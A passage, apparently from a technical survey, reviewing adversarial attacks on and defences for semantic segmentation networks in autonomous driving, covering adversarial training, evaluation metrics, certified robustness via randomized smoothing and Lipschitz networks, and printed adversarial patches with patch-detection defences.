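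White-box attacks do much more damage than transferred ones, which is a further sign that the gradients are sound. Croce and colleagues tested this on ADE20K, a dataset of varied indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 classes. They attacked a PIR-AT network with a clean accuracy of 69.1% at 8/255. Its accuracy was 68.6% when they computed the perturbation on an ordinary network, and 63.1% when they used a less robust adversarially trained one. SEA, which used the network's own weights, reduced it to 33.3%. Keeping the weights secret would therefore protect this network considerably against simple transfer, though an attack designed to transfer, such as SegTrans, might come closer to SEA's result.

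No comparable network for street scenes appears to exist. Croce and colleagues trained only on Pascal VOC and ADE20K. In 2026, Matyasko and colleagues chose the strongest robust network they had for each dataset, which was a PIR-AT network for Pascal VOC and ADE20K and DDC-AT for Cityscapes. They would probably not have chosen DDC-AT if a PIR-AT network for Cityscapes had been available.

The Pascal VOC figures are a poor guide to what such a network would achieve. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the dataset's validation images, and when Halmosi and colleagues left it out, PIR-AT's accuracy under attack fell from 71.8% to 53.0%. On ADE20K, a PIR-AT network with the same encoder scored only 4.9% mIoU at 8/255. Cityscapes is closer to Pascal VOC in its number of scored classes (19), but its frames, like ADE20K's scenes, contain many objects at once.

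It is also unclear how much a robust encoder protects a driving network. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares encoders trained on unlabelled images with a supervised one. On Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, it finds no strong correlation between their robustness on ImageNet and their performance in segmentation. All the networks lost 74% to 84% of their performance under attack, which the paper attributes more to attacks on the segmentation layers than to attacks on the encoder. These were not PIR-AT networks, so the result does not contradict Croce and colleagues, but it suggests that a more robust encoder helps little unless the whole network is then trained on attacked images.

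### EroSeg-AT and the return of mixed batches

The newest adversarial training for Cityscapes comes from Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*. Their attack, EroSeg, works in the opposite direction to TsallisPGD. It begins with pixels that are correct but uncertain, where the network's highest class probability is below 0.8, and then raises the threshold at each step $t$:

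$$\tau_t = 1 - 0.2\,e^{-0.8\,t}$$

The threshold is 0.91 after one step, 0.98 after three and above 0.999 after seven. The idea is that a segmentation network uses neighbouring pixels to correct isolated errors, so an attack should first flip the weak pixels, often at object edges, and let the errors spread inwards.

Starting with low-confidence pixels may suit short attacks because the predicted labels of those pixels change quickly, while TsallisPGD has 300 steps to change confident ones. Song and colleagues report that EroSeg beat PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD on Pascal VOC at every length from 3 to 50 steps. Apparently no test has compared EroSeg with TsallisPGD.

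For training, Song and colleagues generate the adversarial images with three or seven steps of EroSeg. On Cityscapes with DeepLabv3, they report these mIoU percentages:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.09 | 4.04 | 1.54 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 46.69 | 30.61 | 21.92 |
| RP-PGD, 7 steps | 50.54 | 32.84 | 24.62 |
| EroSeg, 7 steps | 50.94 | 33.06 | 25.41 |

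RP-PGD is a 2025 attack that concentrates on object regions and boundaries. EroSeg-AT scores 0.8 points higher than RP-PGD under 20 steps and slightly higher on clean images.

Song and colleagues tested the trained networks only with PGD and CW, an older attack with a different loss. They did not use SEA or any other ensemble, although both SEA and the ten-attack set had been available since 2024. EroSeg-AT's training objective also adds the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones. Halmosi and colleagues found that training on half-clean batches, which also combines these losses, gave no robustness. EroSeg-AT may balance the two losses differently, so it need not fail in the same way.

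The PGD tests may also have been mild. Song and colleagues set α, which usually denotes the step size, to 0.001. If the test attacks also used this step size, ten steps could move a pixel value at most 2.6 grey levels from its starting point, and twenty steps at most 5.1, out of the 8 allowed. That would explain why EroSeg-AT loses almost 8 points between ten and twenty steps, while Gu and colleagues' seven-step network, which they attacked with steps of 0.01, lost less than 2. The 25.4% should count as provisional until someone attacks the network with a full ensemble.

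### A pedestrian missing from a good score

Some metrics can barely drop even when a strong attack does serious damage. Suppose a frame has 1,000,000 road pixels and 2,000 pedestrian pixels, and an attack makes the network label the whole pedestrian as road while it still labels the road correctly. Pixel accuracy is 1,000,000 / 1,002,000, or 99.8%. The IoU is 99.8% for road and 0% for pedestrian, so the mIoU over the two classes is 49.9%.

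The usual practice of pooling the counts over all images before dividing hides the loss again. Halmosi and colleagues call the pooled score class-wise mIoU and compare it with an image-wise mIoU, which divides first and then averages. With $C$ classes, $M$ images, and true positives, false positives and false negatives counted for each class $c$ and image $m$, it is

$$\text{image-wise} = \frac{1}{MC}\sum_m\sum_c \frac{TP_{cm}}{TP_{cm}+FP_{cm}+FN_{cm}}$$

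A second frame has 900,000 road pixels and a nearby pedestrian of 100,000 pixels, all labelled correctly. Over both frames, the network finds 100,000 of the 102,000 pedestrian pixels, so the pooled pedestrian IoU is 98.0% and the class-wise mIoU is 99.0%. The image-wise mIoU is the average of 49.9% and 100%, or about 75%. The network misses one of the two pedestrians entirely, and only the image-wise score shows this clearly.

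PIR-AT showed the same pattern on Pascal VOC. Its clean scores were similar, at 72.1% class-wise and 74.1% image-wise. Under the ten attacks at 8/255, the class-wise score fell to 32.8% and the image-wise score to 13.2%. Halmosi and colleagues call this a size bias, because the network had learned to resist attacks on large objects but not on small ones. In one of their examples, the attacks erased a group of small birds from the segmentation, while a large bird partly survived.

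The choice of measure affects how PIR-AT compares with other training methods. On Pascal VOC, its class-wise mIoU was more than five times that of the SegPGD network trained on whole adversarial batches, but the two were almost level on the image-wise measure. The PSPNet version of the SegPGD network scored 13.3% on the image-wise measure.

Halmosi and colleagues did not find the same gap on Cityscapes. Under attack, their best DeepLabv3 kept a class-wise mIoU of 20.7% and an image-wise mIoU of 21.8%. A typical street frame contains both large and small objects, while a Pascal VOC photograph may show only one small object, and missing it sharply lowers that image's score. The Cityscapes results still suggest that small or rare classes suffer most. The same network labelled 68.8% of pixels correctly under attack, which it could do largely by recognising road, buildings, vegetation and sky.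 Its mIoU was only about twice the roughly 10% that Cordts and colleagues obtained by using the same label map for every image.

Neither score gives extra weight to the objects a driver must not hit. For driving, it would also be useful to know how many individual pedestrians and cyclists the network still detects when an attack targets them.

### The cost on clean frames

In the Cityscapes table, training DeepLabv3 on batches made up entirely of SegPGD images cut its mIoU on clean frames from 67.0% to 33.3%, which is lower than many networks from 2015 would have scored without adversarial training. Pixel accuracy fell by only 9 points, so the loss must have been mainly in classes that cover few pixels. The trained network reached 20.7% mIoU under attack, but a car using it would segment scenes less accurately on every ordinary journey, even if no attack ever happened.

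The calculation used earlier for DAPAS gives the share of frames under attack above which a robust network has the higher average mIoU. If the ordinary network scores zero under attack, that share is L / (L + R), where L is how far the robust network's mIoU falls below the ordinary network's on clean frames and R is the robust network's mIoU under attack.

| Network | Dataset | Ordinary, clean (%) | Robust, clean (%) | Robust, attacked at 8/255 (%) | Frames under attack to break even |
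|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3, whole-batch SegPGD | Cityscapes | 67.0 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 62% |
| ConvNeXt, PIR-AT | Pascal VOC | 77.2 | 75.9 | 34.6 | 4% |
| ConvNeXt, PIR-AT | ADE20K | 41.1 | 31.7 | 4.9 | 66% |

PIR-AT lost little on clean Pascal VOC images but 9.4 points on clean ADE20K images, and it kept very little on ADE20K under attack. At half the perturbation budget, 4/255, it kept 17.2% on ADE20K, and the break-even share fell to 35%. The performance lost in exchange for robustness thus depends heavily on the dataset and on how large a perturbation the network has to tolerate.

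The training recipe also matters, and the Cityscapes figures may come from a poor one. Both groups trained PSPNet with the same type of encoder on Pascal VOC, using batches made up entirely of adversarial images. Halmosi and colleagues started from an ordinary encoder, used three PGD steps and a budget of 8/255, and got a mIoU of 24.3% on clean images and 5.4% under attack. Croce and colleagues started from a robust encoder, used five steps and a budget of 4/255, and got 68.9% and 11.2%. The evaluations differ, but not by enough to explain the 45-point gap in clean mIoU.

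The smaller training budget probably accounts for part of the difference. At 8 levels, no network can reliably distinguish the faint pedestrian from the earlier example, 15 levels darker than the road, from empty asphalt. At 4 levels a network can, so training does not force it to give up such objects. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* cites the PIR-AT results as evidence that training can improve reliability to some extent, but concludes that a significant gap remains. Training PSPNet on Cityscapes with Croce and colleagues' recipe would show how much of the 34-point clean loss comes from the method and how much from the street scenes.

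## Mathematical guarantees for segmentation

Every score in the last section is an upper bound on how well a network does under the worst attack. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that a pixel's predicted class cannot change under any perturbation within a stated size. Researchers can now compute certificates for full Cityscapes frames, but these cover perturbations hundreds of times smaller than a full-frame change of 8/255.

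### A majority vote over noisy copies

Most certified segmentation uses randomised smoothing as described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The method classifies many copies of an image, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the most frequent class.

Let $p$ be the probability that the network assigns class A to a noisy copy. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. For a given $p$, the most fragile network is one whose decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ. Even for that network, the probability of class A falls only to

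$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Class A keeps its majority while this probability is above one half, which gives the certified radius:

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

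With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 64 grey levels) and $p$ = 0.75, the radius is 0.25 × 0.674, or 0.17.

The argument does not depend on how the network works, so misleading gradients cannot inflate the result. The remaining uncertainty is statistical, because the program must estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies. Cohen and colleagues use one small sample to guess the winning class and a second, larger one to find a lower limit for $p$. If that limit does not exceed one half, the program abstains.

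### Two million votes at once

A Cityscapes frame has 2.1 million pixels, and if they all shared the radius of the weakest one, a single unstable pixel would make the certificate useless. With a 0.1% chance of error at each pixel, a frame could also contain about 2,100 false certificates.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) solved both problems with an algorithm called SegCertify. It fixes a threshold τ in advance, usually 0.75, and certifies a pixel only if the votes show that $p$ is above τ. It abstains on the other pixels, and all certified pixels share the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$.

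To limit the errors, SegCertify requires stronger evidence for each pixel as the number of pixels grows. Suppose it classifies 100 noisy copies of a frame. For a single pixel, 89 matching votes would show with 99.9% confidence that $p$ exceeds 0.75. The simplest way to have the same confidence that the whole frame contains no false certificate is to divide the allowed error by the number of pixels, which raises the requirement to 98 votes. Fischer and colleagues instead use Holm's method, which starts with the clearest pixels and relaxes the test as fewer remain. Once fewer than about 470,000 pixels are left, 97 votes are enough.

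The SegCertify tests used 100 Cityscapes frames and HRNet, a convolutional segmentation network trained on noisy images with σ = 0.25. The half-size rows come from shrinking each noisy frame before segmentation and enlarging the result.

| Network input | σ | R | Passes | Accuracy (%) | mIoU (%) | Abstained (%) | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, ordinary HRNet | – | – | 1 | 97 | 81 | 0 | 0.5 |
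| Full size, noise-trained HRNet | – | – | 1 | 91 | 57 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Full size, SegCertify | 0.25 | 0.17 | 110 | 88 | 59 | 11 | 93 |
| Full size, SegCertify | 0.33 | 0.22 | 110 | 78 | 43 | 20 | 93 |
| Full size, SegCertify | 0.50 | 0.34 | 110 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 92 |
| Half size, SegCertify | 0.25 | 0.17 | 110 | 88 | 54 | 6 | 76 |
| Half size, SegCertify | 0.50 | 0.34 | 110 | 86 | 54 | 10 | 76 |
| Half size, SegCertify | 0.50 | 0.82 | 510 | 82 | 49 | 16 | 229 |

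Most of the loss on clean frames comes from training on noise, which lowers mIoU from 81% to 57% before any voting. The smoothed network does about as well as the noise-trained one at σ = 0.25, since it mostly abstains where its label would have been wrong or where the class is excluded from the score. Each frame takes 110 passes through the network, 10 to guess the classes and 100 to test them. The statistical tests alone take about 30 seconds, so this version is far too slow for a moving car.

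The certificate is also slightly weaker than Fischer and colleagues state. They apply it to the label map including abstentions, but the theorem protects only the majority class. An attack of length just under R can lower a pixel's $p$ from 0.75 to barely above 0.5, which would make SegCertify abstain even though the majority class stays the same. By the formula above, only pixels with $p$ above 0.91 on the clean frame are sure to stay above the threshold.

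This matters because a car receives only the attacked frame. If SegCertify certifies a pixel there and the attack is shorter than R, the clean frame has the same majority class at that pixel, so the attack has not changed the label. But the 88% in the table comes from clean frames, and an attack could leave fewer pixels certified.

### What a radius of 0.17 covers

A change of 8/255 to every value of a full colour frame has a Euclidean length of

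$$\sqrt{1024 \times 2048 \times 3}\;\times\;\frac{8}{255} \approx 2508 \times 0.0314 \approx 79$$

This is about 470 times the certified radius. A perturbation of length 0.17, spread evenly over the frame, changes each value by 0.017 grey levels.

In an image stored in whole grey levels, no value can change by so little. Within the radius, an attacker could change at most 1,848 of the 6.3 million values by one level each, 28 values by 8 levels each, or a single value by 42 levels. Changing one colour value from 0 to 255 is outside the certificate. Changing every value by just a quarter of a grey level gives a perturbation of length 2.5, which is also outside the radius.

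The guarantee does cover some perturbations that would harm an ordinary network. Fischer and colleagues used 100 steps of PGD to find a perturbation of length 0.16 that badly damaged an ordinary HRNet's label map, and the smoothed network has a certificate at that length. The example applies mainly to software that handles images as decimal numbers rather than whole grey levels.

A higher threshold gives a larger radius but needs more passes. Even if all 300 copies of a frame agree on a pixel, their agreement does not prove that its $p$ is above about 0.93. The largest radius in the table, 0.82, took 510 passes and is about a hundredth of 79.

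More computation could not close the gap, because a Euclidean limit also allows an attacker to concentrate the whole change in one place. The faint pedestrian from the earlier example, 3 by 8 pixels and 15 levels darker than the road, is only 0.5 from empty road in Euclidean distance. No network can label both scenes correctly and have a radius above 0.25 at those pixels. A nearby pedestrian of 35 by 100 pixels who differs from the background by 60 levels is 24 from the same scene without the pedestrian. A certificate with radius 79 would therefore cover frames from which that pedestrian had vanished.

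Protection against changes of up to 8/255 per value would need a certificate for that limit itself, which smoothing is poorly suited to provide. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) cites several theoretical results that limit the radii smoothing can certify, including one on per-value limits for high-dimensional images.

### Denoisers inside the certificate

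The theorem holds for any network, including a denoiser followed by a segmentation network. Salman and colleagues introduced this approach for classifiers in 2020 as denoised smoothing, and trained their own denoisers. Carlini and colleagues later used ready-made diffusion models as denoisers.

This denoiser removes Gaussian noise of known strength that the defender has just added, so that a network trained on ordinary images can label the noisy copies. Unlike DAPAS or DiffPure, it does not have to remove the adversarial pattern. If it works badly, the votes split and fewer pixels get a certificate, but the certificates remain valid. DAPAS protects the network only if its filter removes the perturbation, which nobody has proved. DiffPure also adds noise and removes it, but it labels the result without counting votes over many noisy copies, so it provides no certificates.

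Laousy and colleagues brought the method to segmentation. They choose the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ, remove all the noise in a single step and pass the result to the segmentation network. SegCertify then counts the votes. These are the certified accuracies on 100 Cityscapes frames, in per cent, with full-size input to the segmentation network:

| Segmentation network | Denoiser | σ = 0.25 (R = 0.17) | σ = 0.5 (R = 0.34) | σ = 1.0 (R = 0.67) |
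|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, ordinary training | None | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| HRNet, ordinary training | Diffusion | 58 | 42 | 24 |
| HRNet, trained on noise | None | 88 | 34 | 6 |
| HRNet, trained on noise | Diffusion | 70 | 55 | 36 |
| Vision transformer, ordinary training | Diffusion | 77 | 65 | 47 |

The denoiser greatly improves the accuracy of networks that were not trained on noise, but at σ = 0.25 the network trained on that noise level does better without it. Laousy and colleagues report a mean accuracy gain of 21 points over earlier methods on Cityscapes and Pascal Context, but the comparison depends on using full-size input. With half-size input, the noise-trained HRNet already had 86% certified accuracy at σ = 0.5, compared with 65% for the transformer with diffusion. Shrinking the image worked better for this HRNet than denoising with a 552-million-parameter diffusion model because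 averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, to about the level the network was trained on.

The diffusion model was at a disadvantage because Laousy and colleagues had to shrink each frame to 256 × 256 pixels for it and then enlarge the result. Its main advantage is that engineers can certify an existing network without retraining it. Using the diffusion model with HRNet raised the time per frame from 93 to 131 seconds.

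Removing the noise gradually, as DiffPure does, gave worse certificates than removing it in a single step. For the transformer at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy fell from 77% to 70% and mIoU from 41% to 27%. In one photograph with σ = 1.0, the gradual version removed a flower pot and a person reading, while the single-step version kept them. This supports the earlier concern that a diffusion purifier might replace an unusual object with plain road.

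### When "vehicle" is certain but "car" is not

Many uncertain pixels switch between related classes. If the model labels a pixel "car" in 60 noisy copies of an image and "truck" in 40, SegCertify abstains, even though both are vehicles. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) arranges the 19 Cityscapes classes in a tree, such as bus under vehicle and vehicle under dynamic obstacle. Its algorithm certifies the broader class when the finer one is too uncertain.

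A first set of noisy copies determines the level for each pixel. A smaller gap between the two most probable classes leads to a broader level. A separate set of copies then supplies the votes. The sets must be separate because choosing the level from the votes would bias the statistical test.

On Cityscapes at σ = 0.25, this reduced abstentions from 7.3% of pixels to 5.2%. Abstentions remain more common at object boundaries, where they fell from 19.3% to 13.7%, than elsewhere, where they fell from 5.1% to 3.7%. On ACDC, a dataset of driving scenes in difficult conditions, abstentions fell from 21.8% to 16.4%.

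Broad labels could make these figures look better than they are, so Anani and colleagues also measure how much information each certificate carries. If the certified class contains $G$ of the 19 original classes, a correct pixel counts as

$$1 - \frac{\log G}{\log 19}$$

A pixel certified as "human", which covers person and rider, counts as 0.76. By this measure, the Cityscapes average rose only from 0.89 to 0.90.

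A broader class can be enough for a car to brake. But the hierarchy does not help with the most dangerous confusion, between a pedestrian and the road, because the only class containing both is "everything", which the algorithm does not use.

### Faster certificates and narrower promises

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid voting altogether. They build a version of DeepLabV3 whose output can change by at most $L$ times the Euclidean length of any change to the input. Such a network is called $L$-Lipschitz. If a pixel's highest class score exceeds the second-highest by a margin $m$, its label cannot change until the perturbation reaches a length of

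$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The limit on the output applies to all pixels together, so an attacker who wants to change several labels has to divide one budget among them. The attacker can change a set of correctly labelled pixels only if the squares of their radii add up to no more than the square of the perturbation's length. The program sorts these pixels by radius and, starting with the smallest, counts how many it can include before the sum exceeds that square. If every pixel had a radius of 0.01, a perturbation of length 0.17 could change at most 289 of them.

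On Cityscapes images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, the Lipschitz network guarantees 77.3% pixel accuracy at a radius of 0.17, compared with 84.8% for SegCertify on an ordinary DeepLabV3 trained with noise. At a radius of 0.1 the two are nearly equal, at 81.8% and 83.1%. The Lipschitz network needs one pass and about 0.1 seconds, while SegCertify needed 120 passes and 63 seconds. Its certificate also has no sampling error. But the design can't use standard transformers, because their attention layers don't limit how fast the output changes with the input.

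The attacker can also concentrate the whole perturbation on one object. In the example with equal radii, 289 changed pixels would be 0.03% of the image but 14% of a pedestrian covering 2,000 pixels. Massena and colleagues can compute the certificate for a chosen class, and did so for growths in medical images. At a radius of 0.1, they could guarantee only that the network would miss at most 61% of the growths' pixels. A similar figure for pedestrians would be more useful to a car designer than overall accuracy.

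Smoothing can also account for location, since distant parts of a frame often have little effect on a pixel's label. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) divides the frame into 24 cells and varies the noise between them. Even with 153,600 samples per output pixel, most settings did no better on Cityscapes than SegCertify. Massena and colleagues cite a running time of 1,204 seconds per image for this method. Formal verification, which calculates the possible outputs directly, can handle per-value limits, but Massena and colleagues note that even the leading verification competitions include only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters.

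Some recent methods get stronger results by giving weaker, probabilistic guarantees. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) draw random perturbations from a chosen distribution, record the network's outputs and calculate a range that will contain most future outputs. They tested this on large segmentation networks, including one for Cityscapes. The guarantee holds with a stated probability for new perturbations drawn in the same way. This is useful for sensor noise, but less so against an attacker, who searches for the rare perturbations that push the output outside the range.

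In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) seek guarantees against natural variation. For each image, their program finds the 500 most similar images in a dataset and adds noise only along the directions in which those images differ. On face images with σ = 0.5, certified segmentation accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 26.9% for ordinary smoothing. This comparison favours the new method, because confining the noise to at most 500 directions means adding much less of it at the same σ. The certificate covers only changes along those directions, and a perturbation computed from gradients would almost certainly include changes in others.

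### Hiding a patch and voting on the rest

An adversarial patch can change its pixels by any amount, so a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length is useless. But the patch covers only one region, so a defender can certify against it by hiding parts of the image. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues do this with demasked smoothing in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022). They assume a single rectangular patch of known maximum size, with any pattern and anywhere in the image.

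For certified recovery, their best version divides the image into vertical columns as wide as the largest patch. It makes five copies, each showing every fifth column and hiding the rest, so that each column is visible in exactly one copy. An inpainting network fills in the hidden columns. An ordinary segmentation network then labels all five pictures, and each pixel takes the majority class.

The patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If all five copies agree on a pixel's label without the patch, at least three still agree on that label when the patch is present, so the label cannot change. In general, if a patch can affect $T$ copies, the proof requires at least $2T+1$ copies. The proof does not require accurate inpainting, but poor inpainting makes the copies disagree.

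Certified detection gives a weaker guarantee. The program slides a wide mask across the image so that at least one position hides the patch completely. It then redraws the hidden part and compares each resulting label map with that of the unmasked image. If a patch changes a label that was stable on the clean image, at least one map differs at that pixel and the program raises an alert there.

Yatsura and colleagues did not test on Cityscapes. These are their results on ADE20K, the dataset of varied scenes, with a transformer that has a clean mIoU of 53.1%:

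| Measure | Detection, patch of 1% of the image | Recovery, patch of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels correct and certified (%) | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| mIoU on clean images (%) | 53.1 | 24.9 |
| Certified share of each class, averaged over large classes (%) | 57.3 | 41.3 |
| Certified share of each class, averaged over all classes (%) | 32.6 | 13.0 |
| Correct pixels with a false alert on clean images (%) | 20.0 | – |

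Recovery reduces clean mIoU by more than half, and small objects probably account for much of the loss. A patch covering 0.5% of a Cityscapes frame would be about 102 pixels square, so each masked copy would hide about 400 pixels between visible columns. A pedestrian narrower than one column would be visible in at most two of the five copies. In the others, the inpainting network would be more likely to fill the gap with road or pavement than with a pedestrian. The majority vote could then remove the pedestrian from the segmentation even when the frame contains no patch. Yatsura and colleagues acknowledge that small objects are fundamentally difficult because a patch may cover them entirely.

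The method takes less computation than smoothing with Gaussian noise. Recovery takes about 11 seconds of GPU time per ADE20K image, calculated from the reported time for the whole validation set, though Cityscapes frames are larger.

In use, the camera may deliver a frame that already contains the patch. Recovery can still certify pixels in that frame, because the proof also covers replacing the patch with the original content. Detection offers less assurance, because its guarantee applies only to pixels that would have passed the test on the clean frame, which the car does not have. *MRCert* (2026) presents a masking defence designed to certify recovery for images that already contain a patch.

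The car's designer must also choose the maximum patch size in advance, and the proof does not apply if the attacker prints a larger patch. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed to certify against patches but leaves the case of an unknown patch size to future work. A patch also grows in the image as the car approaches, so one within the limit at 30 metres may exceed it at 10.

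## Printed patches and other physical attacks

An attacker who cannot access the vehicle's software can still put something in front of its camera. Most research on this threat concerns adversarial patches, printed patterns that an attacker could attach to a billboard or a vehicle. Patches that severely corrupted the label map in stored images of driving scenes did much less damage in a simulator and on a real street. In 2026, other groups showed that repeated stripes and flashing light can disturb a car's depth estimates or the image itself, and an image denoiser offers little protection against either.

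### Strong changes in a small area

A patch of 200 × 400 pixels covers only 3.8% of a Cityscapes frame, but nothing limits how much it can change those pixels. With colour values scaled to between 0 and 1, changing every value in the patch by 100 of the 255 levels gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 192, compared with 79 for changing every value in the frame by 8 levels.

The pattern must also work from many viewpoints. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that noise computed for one image stops working at other angles and in other light, while a printed patch can still work. Researchers prepare patches for this variation using expectation over transformation (EOT) with random positions, sizes and lighting.

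Printing and camera blur smooth out differences between neighbouring pixels, so a printed patch must work without them. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) penalised such differences when computing their patches, and report in the supplementary material to their driving study that this was crucial for real-world use. The resulting patches have broader, strongly coloured shapes. A denoiser trained on faint noise, such as DAPAS, is unlikely to alter them much.

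Even a perfect denoiser would leave a printed patch in place. A denoiser is meant to recover the photograph without errors such as small digital perturbations, but a printed patch is a physical object in the street, so an accurate photograph includes it. To remove the patch from the image, a defence has to recognise a real object as adversarial.

### From stored images to a street corner

*Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* reports the main experiments by Nesti and colleagues. Their attack targets the labels of pixels outside the patch. At each step, they separate the pixels that are still correct from those that are already wrong, compute the cross-entropy gradient for each group and scale both gradients to the same length. They then change the patch in the direction

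$$\gamma\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{correct}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{correct}}\|} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{wrong}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{wrong}}\|}$$

where γ is the share of pixels outside the patch that are still correct. The attack therefore concentrates on correct pixels at first and shifts towards the wrong ones as their number grows. SegPGD has a similar aim, but here the scaling also prevents badly mislabelled pixels from dominating the sum. On ICNet, an EOT patch computed with this loss converged after about 25 passes through the training images, while ordinary cross-entropy was still improving after 200.

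The patches were computed on 250 Cityscapes training frames and tested on the 500 validation frames. BiSeNet and DDRNet, like ICNet, are networks fast enough for real-time use. The table gives mIoU percentages for patches of 200 × 400 pixels.

| Network | No patch | Random pattern | Patch computed with EOT | Patch computed for one fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78 | 67 | 50 | 45 |
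| BiSeNet | 69 | 61 | 29 | 21 |
| DDRNet | 78 | 71 | 59 | 42 |
| PSPNet | 79 | 73 | 23 | 0 |

The random pattern shows how much of the loss comes from putting any unfamiliar object in the picture. The computed patches caused a much larger loss, but the errors spread further in some networks than in others. PSPNet mislabelled areas across the frame, ICNet and DDRNet made errors mainly near the patch, and BiSeNet fell in between.

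Nesti and colleagues then retrained the three real-time networks on simulated images and put patches, each 7.5 metres wide and 3.75 metres high, on billboards at three places in the CARLA simulator. Patches computed for one fixed position had been the most damaging kind on Cityscapes, but here they lowered mIoU by at most 2 points more than a random pattern did. EOT patches lowered it by 1 to 10 points more. A version that used the billboard's exact position and the camera's geometry lowered it by 13 points more in two of the nine combinations of network and place, and by 2 to 6 points more in the others.

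The outdoor test used a patch made for ICNet, printed as a 1 × 2 metre poster and filmed from a car. ICNet mislabelled a sizeable area around the poster, but did not do so when the patch was replaced with a random pattern. Its labels for distant parts of the street did not change. The patch's effect grew as the car came closer.

Nobody had labelled the outdoor frames by hand, so there is no outdoor mIoU to compare with the other results. The effect was clearly weaker than on Cityscapes, perhaps partly because the poster covered only 2 square metres, against 28 for the simulated billboards. Nesti and colleagues chose the size to save money and note that legal billboards can be larger. In the main paper they question the practical relevance of such attacks on segmentation, but in the supplement they say that the attacks could be an actual threat.

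A later article from the same group, *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, again found that the damage is often confined to the area around the patch. Local damage can still matter, depending on where the patch is. In the simulator, ICNet no longer labelled parts of the pavement, where pedestrians walk, as pavement when the billboard was close.

The effect of a patch also depends on whether the attacker knows the network. On Cityscapes, PSPNet scored 23% with a patch computed on PSPNet itself, but 67% to 69% with patches computed on the other three networks, only 4 to 6 points below its score with a random pattern. A manufacturer that keeps its weights secret would therefore have real protection against these patches. But the patches were not designed to transfer between networks, and SegTrans showed that designing for transfer can make small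 perturbations much more effective against other networks.

### Finding the patch and covering it

One way to defend against a patch is to locate it and black it out, which also removes anything else visible in that region. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) locates patches with a segmentation network that has only two classes, patch and not patch. The network processes images before they reach an unchanged object detector.

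Liu and colleagues first trained the patch finder on 55,000 images containing ready-made patches. They then trained it adversarially, computing new patches at every step to make it miss them. This second stage needs neither the object detector nor hand-made labels, because the training program records where it places each patch.

An attacker can still make the finder miss part of a patch, so a second step fills the gaps. It assumes that the patch is a square with a side length $s$ from a short list. Write $M$ for the finder's map of patch pixels. The program considers every possible square $S$ and blacks out the whole of it if

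$$\frac{\text{number of pixels where } M \text{ and } S \text{ differ}}{s^2} \le \rho$$

where ρ is a tolerance. If the finder's errors stay within the tolerance, the true patch is one of the squares that pass, so the mask must cover it. With a tolerance of 30%, for instance, an attacker would have to cause more than 3,000 pixel errors to save any part of a 100 × 100 patch. For patches that may not be square, the program also masks everything the finder marked.

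In their adaptive attack, Liu and colleagues computed gradients through the patch finder, the completion step and the detector together. For the thresholding, they used an approximate gradient, as in BPDA. These are the mean average precision scores, in per cent, on 1,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset with patches of 100 × 100 pixels:

| Defence | No patch | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
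|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Smoothing filter | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Adversarially trained detector | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

Simple filters recovered about two thirds of the loss from a fixed attack, even though they did not remove the patch. The patches were digital and computed for one image and one position, so they probably depended on fine detail that a printed patch would lack. When the attacker took the filters into account, the filters recovered only about a tenth of the loss.

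Segment and Complete still recovered 86% under the designers' adaptive attack. Most of that came from training the patch finder adversarially. The score was 18.7% when the patch finder was trained only on ready-made patches. Adversarial training raised it to 40.5%, and filling in the squares added another 3.5 points.

Liu and colleagues also tested the defence on 138 photographs of printed patches from the APRICOT dataset. It cut the attack's success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 successes to 3. With so few successes, the test is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against a strong printed patch.

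### Unusually strong activations

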